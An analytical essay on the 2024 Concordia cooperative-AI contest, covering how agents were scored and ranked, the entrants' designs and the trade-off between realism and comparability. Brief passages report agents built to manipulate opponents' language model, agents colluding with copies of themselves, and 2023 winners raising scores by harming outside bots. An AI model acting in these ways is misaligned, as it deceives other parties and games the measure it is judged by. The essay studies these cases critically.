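Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways. When they explain their general method, they say they score an agent by the proportion of players in the scenario who follow jointly cooperative strategies. When they detail the contest, they say they base cooperation scores on individual returns.

One agent can score better than another on the share of cooperators but worse on returns. In the strike with four naive altruists, an agent that joins in brings the share of cooperators to 100% and earns 30 coins, while an agent that keeps working leaves the share at 80% and earns 40.

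The contest probably used individual returns. The Cooperative AI Foundation told entrants beforehand that it would rank them on average returns. The rescaling also suggests this, since a proportion already runs from 0 to 1 and wouldn't need theoretical limits. So does the researchers' rule for replacing scores of minus infinity, which no proportion can produce. Readers can check this for each substrate in the scoring functions in the released code for version 1.8.9.

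Smith and colleagues connect the two descriptions by arguing that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well individually, so their individual returns could be used to measure cooperation. They add that defecting "typically" led to lower individual performance. The argument holds if the designers choose the characters and pay-offs well, and fails in cases like the four altruists. A similar expectation had failed in 2023, when the winners raised their score by killing bots, but the 2024 design still depended mainly on choosing scenarios in which one measure would be enough.

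### One model for everybody

Entrants supplied only the scaffold, which is the code around a language model that the organisers provide. Smith and colleagues write an agent as LLM(f(o)), where o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffold and LLM is the model. Besides rewording a prompt, f can keep records, do arithmetic, enforce logical rules and call the model several times before the agent acts.

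The organisers ran every entry on the same small model, Gemma 2. They had more than one reason, but the most important for comparability was that differences in score could not then come from the model. If one team had used a much better model, nobody could have said whether its scaffold helped.

However, the rule doesn't show which scaffold is best in general, because the ranking might have been different with another model. For example, a scaffold that makes the model work through every price in small steps could help a small model that often gets sums wrong but do nothing for a larger one that doesn't. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, and that it sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, which limited what they could learn about cooperation.

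The organisers limited the length of the model's input and output and the number of calls to the model, and they compared the cap on calls to a weight category in sport. Without this cap, a team could have asked the model for fifty possible replies and then to judge each one, at the organisers' expense. The cap also let the organisers work out how long the evaluation could take and what it could cost. Smith and colleagues don't say how many calls were allowed.

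During the evaluation, agents couldn't use plug-ins, outside databases or other services. Teams in the final had to show the organisers their code, and the organisers could withhold prizes from teams that wouldn't release it. Nobody could join more than one team, and the organisers disqualified entries that overlapped too much.

### The veil of ignorance

CBMM describes the entrants' task as designing agents that can play people who need to cooperate in groups that include strangers. Each character had its own memories, personality and social position, and entrants had to write a scaffold that would work for any character because they didn't know which ones their agents would play. Entrants also didn't know the final scenarios or who else would be in them.

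Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their place in it. They say at one point that the life history "remains hidden from the decision process". They probably mean that the designer couldn't see the history but the agent could consult it during the run, since the rule is meant to stop entrants from tailoring an agent to a single backstory. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that the agent had to play a character whose past it couldn't see.

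Entrants knew more about the final scenarios than the veil's name suggests. The organisers made those scenarios by changing the time, the place and the number of players in the same five substrates, and entrants had already practised on all five for two months. Entrants could be fairly sure that there would be another strike, though they didn't know whether it would involve the same workers or happen in the same town.

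The contest's veil of ignorance also serves a different purpose from Rawls's. His imagined people choose fair rules because they might themselves suffer under unfair ones. A contest entrant doesn't face that risk, because the harm falls on the other characters. An entrant who knows nothing about the character can still write an agent that takes whatever it can get, and whether that agent wins depends on the pay-offs and on how the other characters respond.

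## What did the 2024 Concordia contest find, and how firm is its ranking?

Taehun Cha won the 2024 contest with an agent that looked for common ground between the other characters. The agent had come fourth in the first round of the final evaluation, behind three agents that it later beat. Its first-round place ranges from joint second to thirteenth, depending on the counting method.

### Scores on the hidden scenarios

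The organisers tested the 25 entries and their own baseline, the rational agent, on 14 held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues report a mean score of 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005, where 0 is the lowest result a scenario allows and 1 is the highest. The agents averaged nearly 0.9 in one scenario and more than 0.5 in several others, but scored lower in most.

The small standard error means that the organisers measured performance on these 14 scenarios quite precisely, but it doesn't cover how the same agents' scores might differ on 14 new ones. If scenario averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 (a guess), the mean for a new set would have a standard error of about 0.05, ten times larger.

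Before the contest, the designers labelled each substrate with the abilities they thought it required. A statistical model then estimated how each label affected scores. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower where a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues see this as a sign that the tests measured the intended abilities.

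The labels overlap too much for the estimates for individual labels to be very reliable. In the published list, persuasion applies to every substrate except Haggling, coordination applies only to Pub Coordination, and convention following applies only to Reality Show. So if agents did badly in the pub scenarios, they may have been bad at coordinating, or something else about those scenarios may have lowered their scores. Results from five substrates can't separate the effects of eight labels, unless the designers labelled individual scenarios more finely than the list suggests.

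The organisers also fitted measurement layouts, the ability models from the 2023 contest. The top agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the lowest scorers were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These models rely on the same labels, so they don't provide independent support. For some agents, the agent's own average predicted new scores more accurately than any model the researchers tried.

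### Fifteen above the baseline, or five?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's retrospective on the contest says that 15 submissions did better than the highest baseline. Smith and colleagues say that only five did significantly better. Both statements can be true, because a submission can do better than the baseline without doing significantly better.

The rational agent baseline came 16th of 26 on the main ranking, so 15 entries finished above it. A regression that adjusts for scenario difficulty estimates how far each entry's results differed from the baseline's. For five entries, the whole range of plausible differences was above zero. Most of the others did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse.

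About ten entries therefore finished above the baseline but weren't shown to be better than it. The entry directly above the baseline led it by three rating points, which corresponds to winning 50.4% of comparisons. Some of the ten may have been slightly better, but the contest didn't collect enough evidence to tell. The foundation's figure makes improvement over the baseline look about three times as common as the regression supports.

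### What the entrants built

Cha described the winner's core idea as inferring the common ground between other agents "while not forgetting personal expected profit". In a pub scenario, for example, such an agent would look for a pub several friends could accept, then check what it would lose by going there.

The runner-up, fluffyagent, first described the world and the other characters from its limited observations. It then asked the model to reason about this description as a trusted adviser would, and finally combined everything into a decision.

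Hyeonggeun Yun's third-placed agent was based on loss aversion, the finding from behavioural economics that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. The agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest expected loss.

MegaMind, which led the first round, had several "expert" personalities. Based on what had happened so far, it selected the one it rated best for countering the other players. Its designers had found that no single strategy worked in every interaction.

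Two of the other leading entries were cautious. super_agent reasoned about what each character was thinking and applied a risk-averse strategy that its designers had adapted to each scenario. larg_best_option_agent, which came sixth, chose actions that reduced risk while still serving its goals. Some of the leaders may therefore have done well more by avoiding bad deals than by creating good ones.

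Some entrants tried to exploit the other players' language model. The designers of peace_agent had it repeat what opponents said they would do, with selective changes, to disrupt their reasoning. They called the contest "zero-sum", meaning that one player's gain is another's loss. This is true of the competition for places, but not of the scenarios, in which everyone could gain from a deal or an alliance. No agent in the published rankings has exactly this name, so it is hard to say how well the trick worked.

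Other entries tried to recognise agents on their own side, as the 2023 winners had done. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and came 20th. Sherlock looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any, and came 23rd. Identifying a copy was probably harder in Concordia than in Melting Pot. Each character had its own memories and personality, and because every entry used the same model, agents from other entries may have sounded much like copies. Two weak entries don't rule out the approach, though.

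An agent's place depended on more than the idea behind it. A second agent with "loss aversion" in its name came 18th, 13 places below Yun's, though the two may have had little else in common. Many teams watched the public leaderboard and tried to guess their rivals' methods from the agents' names, and a few disguised their own agents' names to prevent this.

Smith and colleagues' survey of 20 teams gives some hints about what helped. Teams that had tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for those that hadn't. But if the respondents were spread evenly across the rankings, the second group can have had only four or five teams. Teams with more time or enthusiasm would also have been more likely both to try several ideas and to finish high for other reasons.

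Teams that spent 11% to 50% of their time debugging did better than those that spent less than 11% or more than 75%. Higher self-rated programming skill correlated with a better rank (−0.81), but higher self-rated experience with language models correlated with a worse one (+0.48). Such experience seems unlikely to have hurt performance, which is another reason to distrust these correlations.

### From scores to ratings

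The foundation had promised a ranking by average returns, but the organisers used Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Smith and colleagues explain that the substrates had different randomised settings, so raw scores weren't comparable between scenarios or even between agents. For example, a merchant's profit and a worker's wages in a strike are on different scales, and one merchant may start with better prices than another.

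Elo avoids adding up such quantities by using only wins and losses. If agents i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted chance that i beats j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

An agent has a predicted 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, 64% if it leads by 100 points, and 76% if it leads by 200. After a comparison, its rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is its predicted chance of winning, and K is a constant, usually 16 or 32. An agent therefore gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

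In the first round, agents interacted with the organisers' characters, not with each other, so a "win" presumably meant scoring higher than another entry in the same scenario.

This solves the problem of scale, but an agent could still win a comparison without playing better if the random settings gave it an easier task. Elo also ignores the size of a win, so beating a rival by 0.01 counts as much as beating it by 0.5. That may have been attractive after the 2023 contest, in which one huge result could make up for several failures.

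The scores could have been pooled after rescaling. Smith and colleagues rescaled them and describe the results as directly comparable. They found that the Elo order closely matched the order of the rescaled averages. The switch to Elo therefore probably made little difference to the first round as a whole, although small differences mattered a great deal near the cut-off for the final.

### How the order moved

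The top five entries played each other in the final. Smith and colleagues refer to both five and six finalists because the organisers added the rational agent as a sixth, as their tables show.

| Agent | First-round Elo | Final Elo | Combined Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) | 1475 (5th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) | 1526 (2nd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) | 1486 (4th) |
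| Cha's agent | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) | 1546 (1st) |
| Yun's agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) | 1524 (3rd) |
| Rational agent | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) | 1443 (6th) |

Cha's rise from fourth to first was not very surprising, because his agent was only 24 rating points behind MegaMind in the first round, which gave it a 47% chance of winning a comparison between them. The gap between Yun's agent and larg_best_option_agent, which just missed the final, was only four points. With K at 16, a single comparison between two evenly matched agents moves each rating by about eight points.

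MegaMind's fall from first to last is more striking. It finished 128 points behind the winner and 26 behind the baseline. Its "experts" may have suited the organisers' characters better than the other finalists, which would be a weakness in an agent meant to cope with strangers. Chance may also have contributed, but it's hard to say how much because the published ratings have no margins of error.

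Ratings from the two rounds can't be compared directly because Elo measures an agent only against the others in the same round. Cha's agent had almost the same rating in both rounds, but the finalists were stronger on average than the first-round agents.

### Letting the scenarios vote

The organisers also recalculated the rankings with methods from voting theory. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. As with Elo, nobody has to decide how many coins are worth one successful strike. The researcher then chooses a rule for combining the votes:

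- Copeland's method gives an agent one point for each rival that it beats on more tasks than it loses, and half a point for each tie.
- Ranked pairs starts with the most decisive head-to-head result and works down, skipping any result that would create a circle.
- Iterative maximal lotteries looks for a winner or, if the leading agents beat one another in a circle, a weighted mixture of agents that no rival beats on average. It then removes these agents and repeats the process with the rest.

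Such circles are a known problem for Elo. In rock, paper, scissors, Elo gives all three moves the same rating and so predicts a 50% chance for each against the others, although the winner of each pairing is certain.

Near-identical entries can also distort the ratings. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the field, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time. This may matter for a contest in which every entry uses the same language model and many have similar instructions.

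Elo can fail to rank an agent first even when that agent beats every rival head to head, as *Soft condorcet optimization for ranking of general agents* also points out. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with five events. Agent C beats agent A in three events and agent B in three, while A beats B in four and C in two. A and C each have six wins, and Elo gives them equal ratings, but Copeland's method puts C first.

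The places below are from the first round, shown next to the Elo places from the final. "Run by run" is an experimental method that compares the agents on each run instead of averaging the runs first.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Labelled "ranked pairs" | Run by run | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
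| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
| Cha's agent | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Yun's agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| larg_best_option_agent | 6 | 7 | 7= | 4 | 6 | – |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 | – |
| BIGAI's synthetic_tom | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 2= | – |

Cha's agent won the final, but Smith and colleagues' tables put it in the top five beforehand under only three of the five ranking methods. Under the other two, it would have missed the final. Their text contradicts these tables at one point, saying the agent was never in the top five before the final. Yun's agent would have missed the final under maximal lotteries, and super_agent would have missed it under Copeland's method. Only MegaMind and fluffyagent reached the top five under every method, and MegaMind then came last in the final on Elo.

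The order may have been unstable partly because three agents beat one another in a circle. The maximal-lotteries method put super_agent, xaurish_v2v_agent and Cha's agent on the same level, just below MegaMind, with weights of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25, which is consistent with such a circle. If so, no ranking of the three could match all their head-to-head results.

The column for ranked pairs is probably mislabelled. MegaMind beat all 25 rivals under Copeland's method, so ranked pairs would have put it alone in first place on the same votes. The column instead shows it tied with super_agent. The column's scores also add up to 325, the number of possible pairs among 26 agents, and Copeland scores always add up to the number of pairs. The column most likely shows Copeland scores for a different set of comparisons, perhaps the individual runs.

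If so, the two columns in which Cha's agent does badly both come from comparing single runs. To see how this could happen, suppose one agent scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 on three runs of a scenario, and another scores 0.4 each time. The first has the higher average, 0.43, but the second wins two of the three runs. Which agent is preferable depends on how much one values reliability.

Counting scenarios as votes doesn't remove chance either. With 14 scenarios, Copeland's method counts an 8–6 win the same as a 14–0 win. If two equally good agents had even chances in each scenario, one would still win more scenarios than the other 79% of the time.

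In the final, every voting method ranked Cha's agent first, followed by fluffyagent, Yun's agent, MegaMind, super_agent and the baseline rational agent. Elo had the same top three but put MegaMind last, even though MegaMind beat super_agent and the baseline head to head under Copeland's method. This can happen if an agent loses heavily to the strongest agents and only narrowly beats the weaker ones.

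The prizes didn't depend on how the organisers counted the final's results. But all the counting methods used the same games, so a replay might have produced different winners. The choice of finalists did depend on the counting method.

No alternative method is clearly correct. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which have several attractive mathematical properties, but they leave the choice to the evaluator. They also used 31,049 games of Diplomacy between people, a seven-player negotiation game, to test how well various methods predicted results. Copeland's method did best, while Borda, another voting method, did worse than Elo. The differences were small, and every method put about eight and a half of the 21 pairs of players in each game in the wrong order, compared with ten and a half for guessing.

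### Reasons for caution

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in the development phase than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. If so, the low evaluation scores don't show the limit of what language models could do.

The evaluation was also harder because some background characters weren't inclined to cooperate, whereas all of them were in the development phase. An agent that trusted everyone could therefore have lost points even if its designer hadn't fitted it to particular scenarios. The organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which complicates the comparison further, since entrants may have tuned their prompts to the old model.

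The final model, Gemma 2, sometimes produced meaningless output, and entrants found that their agents often said one thing and did another. An agent that promises to join a strike and then goes to work may have planned to betray the other workers, or the model may have lost track of the promise. The other workers suffer either way, but only a planned betrayal would reveal much about the strategy the agent's designer chose.

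To look beyond the scores, Smith and colleagues had a language model read the logs, check whether agents followed their intended strategies, and rate them from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness and empathy. According to this analysis, some agents got distracted, acted selfishly or lost sight of their goals. Higher ratings went with higher returns, which is some evidence that cooperation improved returns.

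But the model's ratings seem to have been lenient. It credited Ivy, a buyer who failed to reach a deal, with "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent". If it usually gave this much credit for polite wording, its ratings may partly measure politeness.

### What newer models would do

The scores come from Gemma 2, a small model released in 2024, because Smith and colleagues lacked the computing power to test others. Much stronger models are now available, so the mean of 0.426 shows what those scaffolds achieved with Gemma 2 but is a poor guide to what language-model agents can do at the end of 2026.

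Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the contest's scenarios on models from 2025 or 2026. The scenarios and the entrants' agents are public, but a researcher would have to use the old version of Concordia or adapt the code, because version 2 changed how users put agents together. The original evaluation added agents through a component called a "factory", and the Cooperative AI Foundation explains that version 2 replaced factories with "prefabs".

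The closest available evidence comes from a different testbed. Van Erven (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reran a 2024 study in which groups of language-model agents must avoid using up a shared resource. Models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. The rerun also compared ways of prompting agents to consider everyone's interests, such as asking them to choose without knowing their own position. Older models benefited significantly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

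If the same is true in Concordia, a stronger model would probably raise most scores and might also change the ranking. Running all 25 scaffolds on several current models would show how much of the 2024 ranking depended on Gemma 2.

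## Did the designers give up social realism to make entries comparable?

The designers gave up some realism to make entries comparable, but most of the contests' simplifications saved money or time. Smith and colleagues describe the Concordia contest as a practical version of an ideal measure, limited by computing budget, time and the complexity of designing worlds and characters. In most cases, the organisers could have added realism and still given every entry the same test. The exceptions are learning during the test, human partners and social outcomes that nobody can express as a number.

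### Three uses for one engine

Vezhnevets and colleagues, several of whom helped organise the contest, discuss the conflict in their 2025 description of Concordia's second version. They distinguish three reasons for building a simulated social world. An "evaluationist" wants to find out which AI systems perform better, a "dramatist" wants a good story, and a "simulationist" wants to model how real social processes work. They adapted the distinction from the game designer Ron Edwards's classification of role-playing games.

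In the strike scenario, for example, an evaluationist would give every entry the same workers, wages and number of days. A dramatist might have the boss discover the workers' plans at the worst moment. A simulationist would want workers who behave like real ones, and might learn something from a run in which nobody strikes.

Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the software can serve all three purposes, but one scenario can't serve them all equally well, so a designer has to choose a main purpose for each scenario. They give the Concordia contest as an example of evaluation, where they say a fair comparison matters more than how faithfully the simulation matches reality.

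This is a reasonable account, but it came out after the contest, so it isn't a record of what the organisers decided at the time. The specific conflict it describes is between a satisfying story and consistent physics, which doesn't show that realism makes comparisons unfair. A scenario that can't be equally good for comparison and for modelling might still be excellent for one and fairly good for the other.

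### Pay-offs without preferences

In both contests, the designers decided what each outcome was worth. This let them work out which behaviour was rewarded and, in Concordia, the highest and lowest possible scores. But they didn't find out what people in such situations want.

The contest used numerical scores, so its designers had to specify pay-offs. This was a step back from one of Concordia's original attractions. In their 2023 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues criticised game theory for requiring a modeller to know, or assume, how everyone's choices combine to produce incentives, and they presented Concordia as a way to avoid specifying pay-offs at the outset.

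The choice of point values can change which entry looks better. Suppose a person choosing a pub gets 1 point for each friend who is there and a bonus for being in their favourite pub. An agent that follows the group to another pub meets three friends and gets 3 points. An agent that insists on its favourite pub persuades one friend to come and gets 1 point plus the bonus. If the bonus is 1, following the group scores higher, by 3 points to 2. If the bonus is 3, perhaps because the favourite is the only pub the person can enter in a wheelchair, insisting scores higher, by 4 to 3.

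The organisers could have surveyed people about such preferences and used the answers to set the pay-offs. This would have taken time, but the pay-offs would still have been the same for every entry.

Some social outcomes are harder to score. *SocialGym* (2026) presents 22 social games whose results software can check without a language model as judge. The paper acknowledges that many real interactions, such as resolving a disagreement or building long-term trust, have no clear winner and don't reduce to a single score. A contest that included such interactions would need judges, who might disagree, so its entries would probably be less comparable.

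### Partners from the designers' imagination

Both contests needed every entry to face the same strangers. Smith and colleagues say they based theirs "intuitively" on common patterns of human behaviour, but they don't report measuring, for example, how common naive altruists are or how real stubborn people respond to a good argument. Melting Pot's designers also started from their own idea of how a bot should behave.

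Scripted partners can be realistic, and some simple programs act more like people than language models do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 language models, including Gemma 2 in the size used in the Concordia contest, with published results from human experiments.

The experiments included a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and an ultimatum game. In the public goods game, each of four players receives 20 points per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so contributing one point leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 points better off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing.

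| | People | Gemma 2 | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation rate | 20–50% | 100% | 42% |
| Public goods: share contributed in round 1 | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Public goods: share contributed in round 10 | 15% | 99% | 7% |
| Ultimatum game: share offered | 40% | 22% | – |

The simple program in the first row learns from its rewards, and the one in the next two rows bases its contributions on what others give. Neither is a general model of human behaviour. For instance, the first program's contributions hardly fell in the public goods game. But the programs came closer to the human results than Gemma 2 did in two of the three comparisons and about as close in the third.

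Gemma 2 started the public goods game by contributing about as much as people do. It then contributed far more as the game went on, while people usually contribute less. Eight of the 11 models with enough data matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last.

These were fairly small models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and they played from plain prompts without Concordia's memories and life stories. Stronger models might do better. Still, the results suggest that characters who talk like people may not act like them. The organisers could have made the partners more realistic by fitting their behaviour to data from experiments. That would have taken research time, but entries would have stayed comparable because they would all still have met the same partners.

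Other work points to more specific problems with using language models to simulate people. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, found that simulated societies were idealised because the models tended towards socially desirable behaviour. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that models tend to give the most likely responses, which makes simulated people less diverse than real ones.

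*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) cites large replication studies that found a strong match between experimental effects in simulated and real people. But it also cites studies in which simulated people varied too little, and in which models got the size of effects wrong or missed differences between groups. A model can therefore predict an average well while misrepresenting how people vary.

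The variation matters in a contest about cooperation because replacing a varied group with identical, average people can remove nearly all of the reason to cooperate. In the earlier example of a strike by five workers, an agent gains 4 coins a day by striking if exactly two of the other four strike, and loses 2 otherwise. If two of the others always strike and two never do, striking always gains the agent 4 coins. If instead all four are alike and each has a 50% chance of striking on any day, the average number of strikers is still two, but the chance of exactly two is only 37.5%. The agent's expected gain from striking falls to 0.375 × 4 − 0.625 × 2, or 0.25 coins.

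### One small model

The organisers ran every Concordia entry on the same model, so differences between models did not affect the ranking. But they could also have prevented such effects while using several models, by comparing the entries separately on each one.

Using a single model left out much of the variation between models. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 0% for one model to 100% for several others, and Bin Tareaf concludes that a result from one model isn't evidence about language-model agents in general. Gemma 2 itself went from always cooperating to never cooperating when the prompt gave it a self-interested personality. People also differ in selfishness, but such an extreme switch suggests that the wording of a character's biography could matter more than the entrant's scaffold.

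Even meaningless changes sometimes had large effects. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model and 40 in another. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content, such as a new personality, did in 56 of 111. Organizers who run a contest on one model with one set of wordings can't tell whether presenting the same information differently would change the result.

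The model's small size probably also made the characters less lifelike. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the responses of groups of people in 20 datasets. Larger models did better, but even the best had limited ability.

Adding models would mainly have required more computing power, though perhaps not much more for a small number of models. Bin Tareaf completed 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card. Those agents made one short choice per call, however, while a Concordia scene involves long conversations. Researchers can also mix models within a game. *CoopEval* (2026) ran every combination of its models as players, three times each, totaling more than 50,000 decisions.

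If the rankings had differed between models, the organisers would have needed a rule for combining them, and naming a winner would have been harder. But the difference would also have shown that the best scaffold depends on the model.

### Mostly situations in which cooperation pays

Choosing scenarios that reward cooperation made a high score easier to interpret. It also left out much of what makes cooperation difficult in practice, because people often have to decide whether a deal is worth making at all. Some of the final Concordia scenarios included uncooperative characters, but Smith and colleagues say that most combinations of situation and characters still favoured cooperation.

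The mix of scenarios affects the ranking. Suppose a trusting agent scores 0.8 when cooperation helps and 0.2 when it doesn't, while a wary agent scores 0.6 either way. The trusting agent wins with an average of 0.74 if cooperation helps in 90% of scenarios, but loses with an average of 0.50 if it helps in only half. The two agents tie if cooperation helps in two-thirds of scenarios.

Either contest would be a fair comparison, since both agents take the same tests. But to learn which agent would do better in real life, an organiser has to know how often cooperation pays there. That would require surveying real situations, which is hard, and nobody has a complete list to sample from. Including more situations with no good deal would also make the score a less direct measure of cooperation, because an agent could raise its score by refusing to deal. The organisers could have avoided this by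 reporting separate scores for situations with and without a good deal.

### Nothing carries over

Agents could respond to events within a test, but they couldn't carry what they had learned into the next one. An entry was therefore the same agent in every scenario, the order of the tests didn't matter, and the organisers could run them in parallel.

In doing so, they left out relationships and reputations that last beyond one episode, and norms that develop slowly. Vezhnevets and colleagues had hoped in 2023 that Concordia would help researchers study these processes, including how groups come to make their own rules for sharing a resource.

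Here, more realism would have made entries somewhat harder to compare. If agents learn as they go, an early accident can affect everything that follows. One entry might meet a cheat in its first week and treat everyone with suspicion from then on, while an equally good entry meets the same cheat in its tenth week and is barely affected. The organisers could have given all entries the same sequence of partners, but the partners would have responded differently to each entry, so the histories would soon have diverged. The organisers would have needed many complete histories per entry to average out the luck.

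Longer tests with the available partners might not have been more realistic, and could have been less so, because Gemma 2 behaved like people at the start of the public goods game but not by the end.

### No human players

Neither contest included people as partners or as a standard of comparison. That kept the tests cheap and repeatable and meant Smith and colleagues didn't need an ethics review. But it left out the most direct evidence of how the agents would treat people and how people would respond.

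A human baseline would have cost money, but it would not have made entries less comparable. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a new bargaining game in which people played for real incentives. The researchers then gave the same random starting conditions to language models and to programs that used statistical reasoning. The language models achieved 62% of the possible gains from trade and the people 59%. Without the human result, 62% could have looked like a poor score. The mean of 0.426 in the Concordia contest may look poor too, but nobody knows what people would have scored in those scenarios.

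Using people as partners is harder, because no two entries can meet the same person in the same state of mind. Random assignment makes the comparison fair on average, but it takes many sessions. Suppose scores vary between human partners with a standard deviation of 0.2. The organisers would need about 250 sessions per entry to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between two entries at the usual 5% significance level. Five finalists would need 1,250 sessions. At $10 each, these would cost $12,500, which is more than the contest's whole prize pool.

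Even with enough money, the organisers of a later contest could recruit only similar human partners, not the same ones, and people's expectations of AI agents would have changed in the meantime. Saved bots would therefore be better for comparing a 2028 agent with a 2024 one.

### The same economy with two kinds of agent

Melting Pot and Concordia differ in so many ways that the contests can't show how much the type of agent matters. In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) tried to build the same economy for agents trained by reinforcement learning and for language-model agents in Concordia, and compared the two.

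Each version has six agents, three of them expert builders and three novices. They use wood, stone and iron to build three types of house, and can also trade houses or building skills. They pay taxes, which go towards producing more of the three materials. Under one government, each agent decides how to invest its own taxes. Under another, the agents vote and the government follows the result. Under the third, the government decides.

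In the reinforcement-learning version, agents built the most houses, relative to how much they traded houses and skills, under the government that followed their votes. In Concordia, the results depended on whether the game master prioritized equality or productivity. With equality as the priority, agents seemed to build slightly more under the government that made the decisions itself. With productivity, they seemed to build and trade more when they controlled their own taxes.

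The reward-driven agents have exact incomes and labour costs, and a central planner learns tax rates that serve a stated mathematical goal. A researcher can change one of these numbers and train the agents again. But these agents can vote only by choosing one of six rankings of three materials, and they can't argue about the choice. The Concordia agents have names and can discuss taxes in ordinary language, drawing on what the model learned about taxes and governments in training. But the researcher has less control over what "caring about equality" means, because the language model interprets it. Dizaji also found one case in which the model's summary of the results included something invented.

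The experiment can't establish which version is more realistic. Dizaji ran each setting only once and describes the work as exploratory. The two sets of results also use different measures, ratios in the first and amounts in the second. Even with many more runs, a researcher would need data from people to decide between the versions.

### Precise scores for the wrong thing

The two contests seem at first to show a trade-off between social realism and comparability. Melting Pot had simple worlds and precise scores, while Concordia had conversations, friendships and village politics. Concordia's raw scores were so hard to compare that the organisers used Elo ratings.

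But that problem came mainly from the randomised settings, not the social detail. The organisers could have drawn the settings once and used them for every entry without making the characters less lifelike. If the settings affected all entries alike and accounted for 80% of the variation in scores, sharing them would have cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by 80%.

In the Melting Pot contest, Trivedi and colleagues could separate the leading teams with considerable confidence, but this precision didn't ensure that the contest measured cooperation. Some of those teams had done well by harming bots from outside their team. A score that counted those bots' returns would have been just as comparable between entries, so the organisers could have ranked teams fairly without accepting the harm.

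Researchers who study tests call this a problem of construct validity, meaning how well a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. A test can be precise without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can give the same reading every time and still be useless for measuring height.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses of this kind in nearly all of them. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About a third compared models with a human baseline, and a similar share compared the test with a more realistic setting.

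In some respects, the two contests met these standards better than most benchmarks do. Their organisers defined what they wanted to measure, kept test scenarios hidden, reported uncertainty and examined how agents had earned their scores. Trivedi and colleagues found the harm to outsiders by checking the bots' returns and watching videos of the agents, the kind of error analysis that Bean and colleagues recommend.

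The contests did worse on external validity. Neither compared its scores with human performance or with the agents' behaviour in a more realistic setting, so it is unclear whether an agent that ranks high in either contest would also cooperate better elsewhere.

In 2023, Vezhnevets and colleagues set out a demanding standard for evidence about a simulation. They rank effects in real life highest, followed by controlled experiments, observational data and agreement with existing theory. They say the standard can be lower when a simulation only helps researchers decide what to study next. The contests meet that lower standard, but their rankings wouldn't be enough to justify choosing an agent to negotiate for a real trade union.

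### What an artificial test can do better

Some unrealistic tests reveal things that realistic ones don't. Bin Tareaf tested whether models in the ultimatum game were responding to the pay-offs or imitating people, who often reject offers below about 30 points out of 100. In an altered version of the game, a responder got 40 points for rejecting an offer, so it would earn more by rejecting anything lower. The two explanations predict different choices only for offers between 30 and 40.

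When the models played each other freely, seven out of nine never faced such an offer. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same fixed list of offers from 10 to 50 points, which no real negotiation would produce. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason changed its behaviour at the right point. Another accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Melting Pot's simple games allow similar control. A researcher can add one free rider to a group and see what changes, which is much harder in a village of characters who talk to each other.

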